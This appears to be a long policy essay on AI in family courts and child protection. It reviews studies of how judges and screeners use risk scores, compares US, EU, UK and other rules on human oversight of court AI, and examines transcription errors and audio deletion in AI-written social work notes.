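Imai and co-authors ran a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a pretrial risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses the early data and suggests that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as finding that seeing the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did next. If the recommendations were too harsh, a judge who took little notice of them was overseeing the tool well. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge, and the bail study mainly shows how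 much judges differ.

Reviewers' freedom to disagree with a tool can also make outcomes fairer or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes both effects in the United States. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the racial gap in pretrial release widened. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges regularly departed from it and prevented some of that harm.

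Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is less open to blame if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so public pressure had not made them better at using the tool, and they soon went back to their usual practice.

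A family judge would probably face similar pressure. If she sends a child home against an AI system's advice and someone then hurts him, people will ask why she disregarded the warning, but if she follows the advice and removes a child who would have been safe at home, she will probably never learn that she made a mistake.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence about when this helps, so it is hard to call their review a success or a failure. The findings do show that combining an accurate tool with a human who has the final say does not automatically produce better decisions.

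### What carries over to family judges

None of these studies tested family judges, whose work differs in important ways from bail and hotline screening. The Colorado teams settled about three-quarters of reports in under 15 minutes. A judge in a contested care case hears evidence for days, and lawyers on several sides look for mistakes. But a family judge often decides alone, while the Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, so one doubtful colleague could delay a bad decision.

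Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a model's forecast as f(X), where X is the recorded information about a person. They write a judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the data and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a witness's manner. A hearing adds to both U and ε. Callum's judge may learn that a neighbour takes him to nursery whenever his mother is ill, but the judge may also come to dislike his father for mumbling. Most of the bail judges were apparently poor at separating the relevant information from the noise. A family judge has more help, because an advocate can test the story about the neighbour and an appeal court can read her reasons, which is a good reason to hope, though not to assume, that she would do better.

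A score could also influence the judge without misleading her about any fact. Lee and colleagues describe laboratory research by Green and Chen in which risk assessments changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. This matters especially in family court, where so much of the judge's task is weighing considerations against each other. A judge who has seen the words "high risk" may give more weight to Callum's safety and less to his tie to his mother than she otherwise would. Checking the score for errors would not reveal this, because the score could be correct.

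College admissions resemble family cases in that no later event proves a decision right. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a model's score from 1 to 10. They built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, and chose at random which score the officer saw. Despite the paper's title, they did not show the officers how uncertain the scores were. Seeing the more favourable score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

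Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model produced the score. They may be right, but the effect could still be large relative to an applicant's chances. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed were admitted when the officer saw the lower score, so the estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points is about a tenth of their chances. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, or more than a quarter. Even an effect of that size would be hard to detect in an experiment with thousands of applicants, and a family court would have far fewer cases.

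All of this research concerns scores or recommendations, but a family judge is more likely to receive AI-written text, such as a summary of the file or a draft of part of a judgment. Quotations and dates in that text are easier to review than a score because the judge can look them up in the file, so she will rarely "correct" one that was right. This means that r in the earlier formula is close to zero and every error she catches is a gain. Checking the file does not help with a sentence such as "the mother has limited insight", which is an opinion that no document can confirm.

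Omissions are a more serious problem. The Allegheny screeners noticed missing history because they could look at the original records, but a summary is meant to save the judge from reading them. Suppose an AI tool reduces a 2,600-page file to 20 pages and leaves out a health visitor's note that Callum's mother has been sober for five months. The summary will still read well, and only someone who already knows about the note is likely to notice that it is missing. To check for such gaps herself, the judge would need about 43 hours to read the full file at a minute a page. The mother's lawyer has a better chance of noticing because she knows what helps her client's case.

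### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rules that require a human reviewer assume that people can catch a tool's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot.
3. So these rules make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong the blame falls on the reviewer.

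The second premise fits most of the bail judges. It fits the Allegheny screeners only partly, since they caught many scores that were too low but still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly flagged. It does not fit Colorado well, where people with a score seem to have made better decisions than people without one. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about people in general. A narrower version is still defensible: nobody can assume reviewers will catch mistakes in a given setting until someone has measured whether they do. Green's own remedy is for agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the tool.

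His conclusion has better support than his second premise, because there are some flaws that even an excellent reviewer cannot catch. For example, Allegheny's tool could give a family extra points for a history of mental-health or addiction treatment. A screener who sees only the words "High-Risk Protocol" cannot know that those points made the difference, and so has no reason to override the tool. The county's assurance that workers can always override it does not address this problem.

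Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can protect a judge who follows it, while Green worries that the reviewer takes the blame for the tool's failures. Both effects give the reviewer a reason to agree with the tool, because she can share responsibility for a decision that follows its recommendation but is solely responsible for one that departs from it.

None of this justifies removing the reviewer, because without screeners every wrong score in Allegheny would have gone straight to a decision. Green's argument is strongest against officials who treat having a reviewer as sufficient reason to buy a tool.

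### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers did best when they had relevant information that the model lacked. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, the Allegheny screeners had the correct records, and the best bail judges seem to have used information of their own. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the student-advising programme at Georgia State University which estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge the algorithm lacked. In Colorado, the agency kept the tool's information narrow, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. A judge who sees only the model's inputs, or only its summary of them, lacks the main advantage that made review work elsewhere.

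She also needs time. Almost all the benefit in Colorado came from difficult reports, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Long discussions may only reflect hard cases, so this does not prove that more time would help with other reports. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. Vos's worry about judges facing 1,000 machine-prepared decisions is therefore well founded. Even in a long hearing, though, people may not spend the time on the AI's part of the evidence.

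Reviewers' authority to disagree with a model depends partly on how much time and effort disagreeing takes. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close flagged reports, and still closed about a third of them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited supply that workers have to ration, saving some for the cases where they will do the most good. The researchers looked for signs of this in the records of homelessness services in St Louis, where departures from the usual allocation were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing patterns could explain that, and the researchers had to infer the usual allocation from past decisions, so this is weak evidence about AI. The idea is still useful for an agency where every override takes up a supervisor's time. A judge needs nobody's permission to disagree, but a social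 worker who is entitled to correct machine-written notes may not have time to do so at the end of a long day.

Feedback is the hardest of these to supply. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not normally learn what happened after their decisions, except in the very rare cases when a child died or nearly died. A screener who hears only about the children she failed to protect will learn to investigate more families, whether or not the investigations help.

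Even perfect records couldn't show a family judge what would have happened if she had made a different order. Bail judges have a similar problem with the defendants they detain, and Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to get around it. A childhood also takes far longer to assess than a period on bail, and people can disagree about whether it went well.

The half that a judge could see would also mislead her. If Callum goes home and someone hurts him, new proceedings and perhaps an inquiry will follow, but if he goes into care unnecessarily and does reasonably well with his foster carers, the decision will look like a success. A court that told its judges how their cases turned out could therefore unintentionally teach them to remove more children. Studies of the average effect of removal partly correct for this, though they cannot show which of a judge's own decisions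 were mistaken.

Mistakes in AI-written text are much easier to learn from than mistaken predictions about a child. If a court keeps the recording of a hearing, someone can compare it with the transcript and tell the judge within a week which errors she missed. Someone can also check a summary against the case file. A judge could become good at checking an AI system's account of the evidence this way, but she has no comparable way to learn to check its predictions.

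## Rules on what AI may do in deciding a child's case

Judges can check AI's account of the evidence more easily than its predictions, so a sensible rule might let AI help with the case file but not with deciding the outcome. Some existing rules come close to this, but most of them don't mention children. Several also depend on whether a human took part in the decision, which is a poor guide to whether anyone caught a mistake.

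### The American guidelines that name family relations

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts sorted courts' uses of AI into four tiers of risk in *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (February 2025). The consortium is a joint project of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports American courts, and the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The consortium revised the tiers in *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (August 2025).

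In the August version, minimal risk covers spellcheckers, meeting summaries and kiosks that direct visitors around the courthouse. A person only has to supervise these generally, as a "human on the loop." Moderate risk covers legal research, transcription and routine filings, and a person has to verify the content. High risk covers output that interprets or applies the law in a way that could directly affect someone's rights, such as a draft opinion or a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A person has to engage with it closely and make the final decision. Unacceptable risk, the top tier, covers automated decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health and housing.

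The February guide had already put family relations in the top tier and said that AI "should not be used" to automate such decisions. The August text says AI should not make these decisions "even if humans are in the loop", which seems to stop a software company from arguing that its tool automates nothing because it only recommends and a judge decides. The consortium also added two uses to the top tier: assessing whether a witness is credible, and producing a first draft or assessment that could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". It moved drafting a judicial opinion from moderate risk, where it had been listed with legal research, to high risk.

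The warning about first drafts fits Green and Chen's laboratory research, because even an error-free draft could change how much weight a judge gives to risk.

The ban is harder to interpret. If a human in the loop has made the final decision, AI has not made it, so the ban forbids nothing. Perhaps the consortium meant only judges who sign whatever the AI produces. The tier's definition supports this reading, since it concerns automated technology "for final decisions". But the sentence about first drafts goes further, because a draft is not a final decision. If the ban covers every draft that might sway a judge, it covers almost every draft judgment. Yet the consortium places opinion drafting in the high-risk tier and allows it with close review.

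One way to reconcile the two tiers is to ask what the judge had decided before she saw the AI's text. If she has already decided that Callum should live with his aunt, and has worked out why, a tool that puts her reasons in order is unlikely to change the result. If she asks for a draft before making up her mind, she is reviewing a result the tool generated. The consortium does not make this distinction, but it would be workable.

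"Family relations" also doesn't distinguish minor disputes from serious ones. Read literally, it covers parents who are willing to let AI decide who has their daughter for the first week of August. But if the ban covers only automated final decisions, a court could still have AI write the first draft of a judgment that permanently removes a child.

Courts do not have to follow the consortium's guidelines, and the consortium has no power to discipline a judge who ignores them. The White House's memoranda on AI bind federal agencies, not state courts. Some states have made their own rules, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, an Australian comparison of court policies, lists several. Delaware's judges "may not delegate their decision-making function". In South Carolina, nobody may use generative AI to draft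 orders or opinions without direct human oversight and approval.

California requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use, but this binding rule covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A similar standard covers judges' use of generative AI in deciding cases, including children's cases, but it is only a recommendation.

### Five uses in one care case

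Suppose an American court that has chosen to follow the August guidelines hears Callum's case, and somebody offers the judge five pieces of AI output.

| AI output | Likely tier | What could move it up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the hearing | Moderate | Little, if someone checks it against the recording |
| Summary of the case file | Moderate | Opinions about the evidence or the witnesses |
| Risk score for Callum | High | The judge seeing it before she has weighed the evidence |
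| Draft judgment | High | The judge asking for it before she has decided |
| Proposed order saying where he should live | Unacceptable | Already in the top tier |

Only the transcript is easy to classify, because the consortium lists transcription by name. It also lists summaries of meetings (minimal risk) and of case law (moderate risk), but not summaries of contested evidence. A summary of Callum's file could belong to several tiers at once. A list of his medical appointments is easy to verify, but a sentence saying that his mother's account of the climbing frame is unconvincing assesses a witness's credibility, which puts it in the top tier. A court following the guidelines would be wise to ask for a timeline with page references, without commentary.

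The risk score seems to count as high-risk, since the consortium's high-risk category includes predictions of risk in pretrial release, sentencing "or other legal decisions". A judge could then look at the score if she actively engaged with it. Allegheny County has been stricter, keeping the score away from the courts altogether.

For the order, it also matters whether the judge has already decided when AI is used, even though the wording could be the same either way. If AI recommends that Callum go to adoptive parents, the ban seems aimed at that kind of use. If the judge has already announced in court that he will live with his aunt, and a clerk uses AI to put that decision into the standard form, the result is closer to a routine order, which the consortium treats as moderate risk.

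### Judges' tools under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk and places duties on the companies that make systems for those uses and on the bodies that use them. The list includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. *Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, says these systems are listed because of the risk of bias, error and opacity. It also says that humans must make the final decision, but a recital only guides how courts read the Act and creates no duty of its own.

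The entry does not mention families, so a tool that drafts judgments about adoption is in the same class as one that drafts judgments about unpaid invoices. The Act permits both if they meet its requirements. An AI system that proposes where Callum should live is therefore lawful in principle in the EU, though the American consortium would probably call it unacceptable.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on what the maker intends the system to do. American agencies regularly describe their models as decision support, but under the Commission's reading that description would not be enough to avoid the rules.

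The rules do not cover purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments or assign cases to judges. A tool that is covered can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves work that a person has already finished, or does something similarly limited. These exemptions are not available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or likely behaviour.

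We can sort Callum's five items again using the Commission's examples, which also appear on its web page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. This assumes he lives in Ireland, since the Act does not apply in England.

The transcript is outside the high-risk class because the tool's purpose is only to record what people said, although the European Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights. This is a weak point in the scheme, because a transcript that wrongly shows Callum's mother losing her temper is just as harmful even if the software was meant for clerical work.

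A timeline with references to the documents is also not covered. A tool that picks out the key arguments from a transcript may be covered, and so may one that evaluates what is relevant to the decision. Oddly, the Commission is less strict about summaries that officials use. Its page *Essential Services* exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. That condition matters a lot, because an official who had time to read the reports properly would have less need of a summary.

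Using AI to draft a judgment is high-risk. If the judge writes her own judgment and then asks AI which facts in the file she has failed to mention, the tool can be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. The Commission thus roughly distinguishes AI that works on a decision before the judge does from AI that works on it afterwards, a distinction the American guidelines lack. The use Birss describes, in which judges have AI look for inconsistencies in their drafts, clearly falls on the exempt side.

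The draft guidelines give no example of a risk score in a family court, but they mention "determining risk" as an activity that distinguishes a system from clerical tools. A score for Callum would almost certainly involve profiling. If the court itself used such a score, it would be hard to argue that the system was not high-risk.

Courts cannot avoid the rules by splitting a tool into parts that each look harmless. If one program transcribes the hearing, another summarises it and a third suggests an outcome, the European Commission would assess the three together as a single system.

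The entry on courts does not cover AI that parties and their lawyers use. In Ireland, the parties include the state agency that applies to the court for care orders. A psychologist or social worker whom the court appoints may count as acting for the court, but one whom a party instructs does not. The Act's rules for judicial tools could therefore apply to one parenting assessment but not to another that contains the same AI-written paragraph.

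General-purpose assistants such as Copilot create another gap. A system that its maker did not intend for judicial work does not become high-risk merely because a judge pastes a case file into it. A court that officially adopted such an assistant for drafting judgments might take on the maker's duties under the Act's rule on people who change a system's purpose. That rule would be much harder to apply to a judge acting alone.

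### What Article 14 asks of the judge

*Article 14* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, sets out what human oversight means for high-risk systems. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The body using the system has to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise the risks that may remain after the Act's other measures, such as those on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping.

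These requirements are sensible and match some of what reviewers needed in the studies of child-welfare agencies. But Article 14 only requires that the judge be able to do these things, and doesn't require anyone to measure how often she does them. Allegheny's screeners had the authority to override the tool and still acted on most of its mistaken flags. A judge can also be aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it.

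Nobody has to comply with the duties for this class of system yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the date now given in *Article 113* of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that makers are supposed to follow.

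According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone significantly changes its design, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The guidelines are not yet final. The Commission published a draft in May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. Sixteen arbitration bodies objected during the consultation that the draft risked putting duties on the wrong people.

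Their complaint is somewhat relevant to separated parents, because the Act also covers AI that private dispute-resolution bodies use in place of a court. If the parents in the August dispute went to an arbitrator who used AI to apply the law to their facts, the tool could be high-risk even though they disagree only about a week's holiday.

### Are child-welfare agencies' tools covered?

The Act is unclear about the tools that agencies use before a case reaches court. Its list of high-risk uses does not name child protection. The list is exhaustive and only a formal amendment can add to it, so a national court cannot extend it to child protection just because the stakes are similar.

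The nearest high-risk entry is the one on essential public services, which covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for help. The European Commission's examples include a tool that decides which people get scarce hours of home care. A model that ranked families for parenting support would probably be covered too. A model that picks out families for investigation is different, because an investigation is not a service that anyone applies for. One argument for covering it is that the Commission treats a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, because a flag brings further scrutiny. But a claimant under that scrutiny can lose a benefit, which fits the wording of the entry much better than losing a child does.

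*Law Enforcement*, another of the European Commission's pages of examples, classes a score for a person's risk of becoming a victim of domestic violence as high-risk, including when it draws on social services records. The page also gives the example of a criminal court using such a score when it issues a restraining order. If the police scored Callum's risk of becoming the victim of a crime at home, the system would be high-risk, but it is uncertain whether the Act's main requirements would apply if social workers used an almost identical score.

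AEQUITAS, a research project on fairness in AI, examined a tool that flags children who may be at risk. Its *Introduction and background* argues that the tool does not directly affect people in the areas the Act lists. It also argues that any bad outcomes for parents are likely to be justified and proportionate, assuming the flags are accurate and people use them responsibly. The first argument may be correct, but the second relies on assumptions that regulation is supposed to check.

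The Act is currently clearest about judges, whose mistakes lawyers and appeal courts can already point out, and least clear about screening, where a wrong decision may never be noticed.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Data-protection law restricts decisions according to how they are made. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The preamble adds that such a decision should not concern a child.

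Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Taking a child into care has legal effects, but a judge who has read the file and heard the parents has not decided solely by automated means, even if an AI recommendation was what most persuaded her. Data-protection regulators also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Article 22 is therefore more useful for challenging decisions by agencies than decisions by judges.

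In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person would have had no protection against the agency, and only the agency knew how the score worked.

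The ruling concerned a contract with a bank, so applying it to child protection requires some inference. If a company supplies risk scores to a child-welfare agency and the screeners investigate nearly every family above a certain number, the score could count as the decision, provided that an investigation affects the family seriously enough. A parent whose children have been interviewed at school by social workers would surely say it does. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to Allegheny, where supervisors often overrode the highest scores. It would be difficult to argue that the Colorado teams drew strongly on their scores.

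This test depends on how closely people follow the tool, which the Colorado trial suggests is a poor guide to whether the tool helps. An agency whose staff ignored a good score at random would look better under Article 22 than one whose staff followed it sensibly.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This improves on "solely" alone, because a person who signs a list of 1,000 machine-prepared decisions is involved, but hardly in a meaningful way. The Act leaves ministers to decide by regulation what else should count.

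In other respects the British change loosened the law. Organisations may now fully automate serious decisions about people, on most legal grounds, if they tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if she asks. Human oversight therefore comes after the decision. That may be adequate for a refused loan, but in an emergency removal the child would already be with strangers by the time a human reviewed the case.

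The looser rule has limited effect in child protection because the stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive information, including health and ethnicity. Child-protection files usually contain health information, such as the record of Callum's bruises. To automate a decision using those records, a council would need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal basis, such as an authorising law. The GDPR and the AI Act also contain rights to information or an explanation, which matter more once a parent wants to challenge what has happened.

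### What judges' own rules require

The judicial leadership in England and Wales reissued its AI guidance for judges in April 2025 and again that October. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that the April version allows generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool". Judges remain personally responsible for what they produce. The guidance suggests they could use AI to summarise long texts, but advises against relying on it for legal analysis. In an article for Local Government Lawyer, the barrister Edmunds notes that, under the October update, judges should watch for invented material in AI output. She also asks whether the family courts need further rules for parents and others who use AI, since the guidance is for judges.

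Judges do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They have never had to disclose their notes or their conversations with colleagues, and requiring them to disclose every spelling check would be unreasonable. But if an AI summary of Callum's file left out something that helped his mother, nothing in the guidance would ensure that her lawyer, the person most likely to notice the omission, knew the summary existed. It seems a mistake not to require disclosure when AI has summarised disputed evidence.

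Colombia requires judges and staff to disclose whether they used AI in a judicial decision and, if so, how and with which tools. The High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits using AI for decision-making or legal reasoning, and tells courts to record every use of AI and how a person verified the output. New Zealand, like England, does not require judges to disclose their use of AI. Kerala's record would be the most helpful for finding out later what went wrong, but keeping it takes time, which family courts are short of.

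Colombia based its rules on draft guidelines from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency. The draft, released for public consultation in 2024, contains 13 principles for courts. It encourages courts to consult the people affected before adopting an AI system and to publish key information about how they use it. UNESCO cannot force courts to follow the guidelines, so they take effect only where a country's judiciary adopts them, as Colombia's did.

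The Philippine Supreme Court's framework is among the most demanding. Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts* reports that the court approved it on 18 February 2026 and that it covers judges, court staff, people who use the courts, and technology suppliers. The full court must authorise each AI tool before anyone uses it, and each tool must go through a pilot before wider use. Anyone who uses a tool must disclose its name and version, what they used it for, and how much human oversight there was. The framework also requires training against automation bias and a risk assessment before deployment.

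The Philippine rule about decisions is much weaker. It says no AI output may be the "sole basis" for a judgment, which repeats the problem with "solely" in the GDPR. A judge who read an AI recommendation to remove a child, glanced at one report and agreed would have two bases for her decision. The approval process is the main protection for families in the Philippines, because somebody has to examine the tool before a judge can rely on it. How well that works will depend on what the Supreme Court requires before approving a tool. A trial that planted errors in summaries and counted how many the judges caught would reveal far more than a demonstration by the supplier.

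Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR makes a court order about a child invalid just because someone broke the rules on AI. Even if a software company were fined, Callum's mother would still have to persuade a court that the decision itself was unfair or wrong to bring him home.

| Rule | Who is bound | Are children's cases named? | What the human must do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
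| US consortium guidelines, August 2025 | Nobody, unless a court adopts them | Yes, as "family relations" | Make the decision without leaving it to AI | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | No | Understand the system and be able to override it | Fines, though each country decides how far to fine public bodies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Only children in general, in the preamble | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Complaints, fines or compensation |
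| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | No | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene on request | Complaints, fines or compensation |
| Judicial guidance, England and Wales | Judges and their staff, as guidance | No | Take responsibility for everything in the judgment | No set penalty; a party can appeal a flawed decision |
| UNESCO draft guidelines | Nobody, unless a judiciary adopts them | None reported | Consult before adopting AI and disclose its use | Nothing |
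| Philippine framework | Judges, court staff, court users and suppliers | None reported | Decide on more than AI output, and disclose its use | Possible discipline of judges and staff by the Supreme Court |

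## Checking AI-written reports and records used as evidence

These rules deal mostly with AI that helps someone reach a decision, and much less with AI that writes the evidence. According to an April 2026 lecture on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools. A judge can check such a document only through the person who filed it, the people it describes, and any surviving notes or recordings.

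### From the kitchen table to the witness box

Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe tools that dozens of English councils are piloting to record assessment meetings, transcribe them and summarise them in a standard template. The note that Callum's mother "lost it with him" in the supermarket could have started as a transcription error. She might have said that she lost him and then found him by the tills, while the social worker's phone was recording on the kitchen table with the television on.

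| Stage | What can go wrong | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The television drowns out a few words | The social worker, who heard them |
| Transcript | "Lost him" becomes "lost it with him" | Anyone who plays back the audio |
| Summary | "Mother lost her temper in public"; the tills disappear | Anyone who reads the transcript |
| Social worker's edit | He skims it, or leaves it for two months | The mother, if someone shows her the note |
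| Statement to the court | The sentence joins a list of worrying incidents | The mother and her lawyer |
| Cross-examination | He no longer remembers the conversation | The judge, who has two accounts and no recording |

The mistake gets harder to spot as the text gets tidier. In the transcript, "lost it with him" comes just before a line about finding him by the tills, so a careful reader might wonder what she had actually said. The summary leaves out that line. In the statement to the court, the sentence appears near the description of the bruises and reads as if the social worker knew it first-hand.

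Some tools make this kind of error more likely. In a 2026 blog post covered in Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of JUSTICE, explained that when the audio is poor or contains long silences, a language model infers what is missing. The output is then more likely to be plausible, but also more likely to contain something nobody said. Lefley calls this "a hallucination risk as a design choice". If the tool wrote "inaudible" instead, the social worker would know which passages to check.

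He is the best person to catch the mistake, because he heard the conversation and can still correct the note, but he has to do it soon. If he first reads the note properly on the night before the hearing, he may have no other memory of the visit to compare it with, and he would then sincerely say under cross-examination that the note is accurate.

### What social workers have found

The most useful evidence about AI transcription tools in practice comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). They did this work in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to a commentary by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

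Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits from the tools, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Parker (2026), one of the Institute's directors, explains why in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they are meant to help, and many of those interviewed said the tools freed up time for that work. Councils have adopted the tools quickly, and 85 were using one particular tool in 2025.

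The same social workers had caught serious mistakes in the tool's output, including "gibberish" around names and reports of suicidal thoughts that the person had not expressed. The interviews cannot show how many mistakes got through, because social workers could describe only the ones they noticed. A wrong phrase about a supermarket is much easier to miss than an invented suicide risk, which is alarming enough that most people would notice it in their own notes.

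Some people spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary and others spent hours, and Parker says it is unclear how much checking is enough. How much time the AI saves depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose the visit to Callum's flat lasts an hour and the social worker used to spend two hours writing it up. If he reads the AI's draft in ten minutes, he saves nearly two hours, but if he plays back the whole recording as he reads, he saves less than one. One team leader thought that managers might eventually use the saved time to shorten appointments or raise caseloads, and checking would probably be the first task dropped.

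Still, AI-written notes should be compared with the notes social workers would otherwise write, which are not very good either. A tired social worker typing from memory in the evening also forgets things and gets phrases wrong. Parker accepts that a responsibly used tool may do as well as an overstretched social worker or better. The tool also lets the social worker watch Callum's face during the visit instead of looking at a notebook. No independent study has yet compared the accuracy of the two kinds of notes.

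Even a patient check would miss some errors. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports a study in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it generated and summarised case notes. In a care case, a summary that makes a mother's depression sound mild might help her by hiding a risk to her child, or hurt her by keeping her from the treatment that would let her keep him. Every sentence in the summary could be defensible, so the social worker would find nothing to correct. The bias appears only when someone runs the same notes through the model with the sexes swapped, which the council or the supplier should do.

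### Keeping the recording

JUSTICE's main complaint concerns the audio, which some tools delete within 30 days as standard. Even if the visit took place on the day the council applied to court and the case met its 26-week target, the tool would delete the recording about five months before the case ended. In a case as slow as *Re B*, it would do so more than a year before the end.

Lefley calls this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards. Her example is a council that relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts to prove its case. If the parent replies "I didn't say that", the court has no authoritative way to check. The missing audio can also help a dishonest parent through what lawyers call the liar's dividend, because she can dispute an accurate note knowing that nobody can prove her wrong.

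Courts managed without recordings to back up social workers' notes, but recordings matter more when AI writes the notes. A handwritten note was a person's own account of what he had heard, and a lawyer could test his memory of it. With an AI note, the social worker may be defending words that he neither wrote nor remembers. Somebody also now makes a recording and then throws it away, whereas in the past there was none to keep.

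According to Lefley, the joint operating procedure for police and prosecutors stresses the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it for a criminal case. A parent who may lose a child should arguably have the same protection. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for this safeguard in the government's research on AI court transcripts.

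Some parents already make their own recordings. Guidance from the Family Justice Council, described in Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* (2025), says the recording of professionals is growing, partly because of distrust of social workers' records. It warns that covert recording can harm children, and advises organisations to consider recording openly where trust has broken down. If Callum's mother records the visit on her phone and the local council deletes its own recording, she has the only one left and can decide whether anyone else hears it.

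Disk space is probably the smallest problem with keeping the audio, since an hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 30 megabytes. Privacy is a harder problem. The social worker also speaks to Callum alone, and a recording of what he said about his father could reach his father through the court papers. A mother who knows that the council will keep a recording of her for a year may not admit that she is struggling. JUSTICE therefore wants judges, lawyers, social workers, families and regulators to agree a standard that preserves audio while limiting how much data councils hold, and does not propose a fixed period itself. It thinks expecting suppliers to change their tools unprompted is unrealistic. One workable rule would be to keep a recording for as long as the child's case is open, including any appeal, and to delete it promptly if the council closes the case without going to court.

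### An expert's reports in Cornwall

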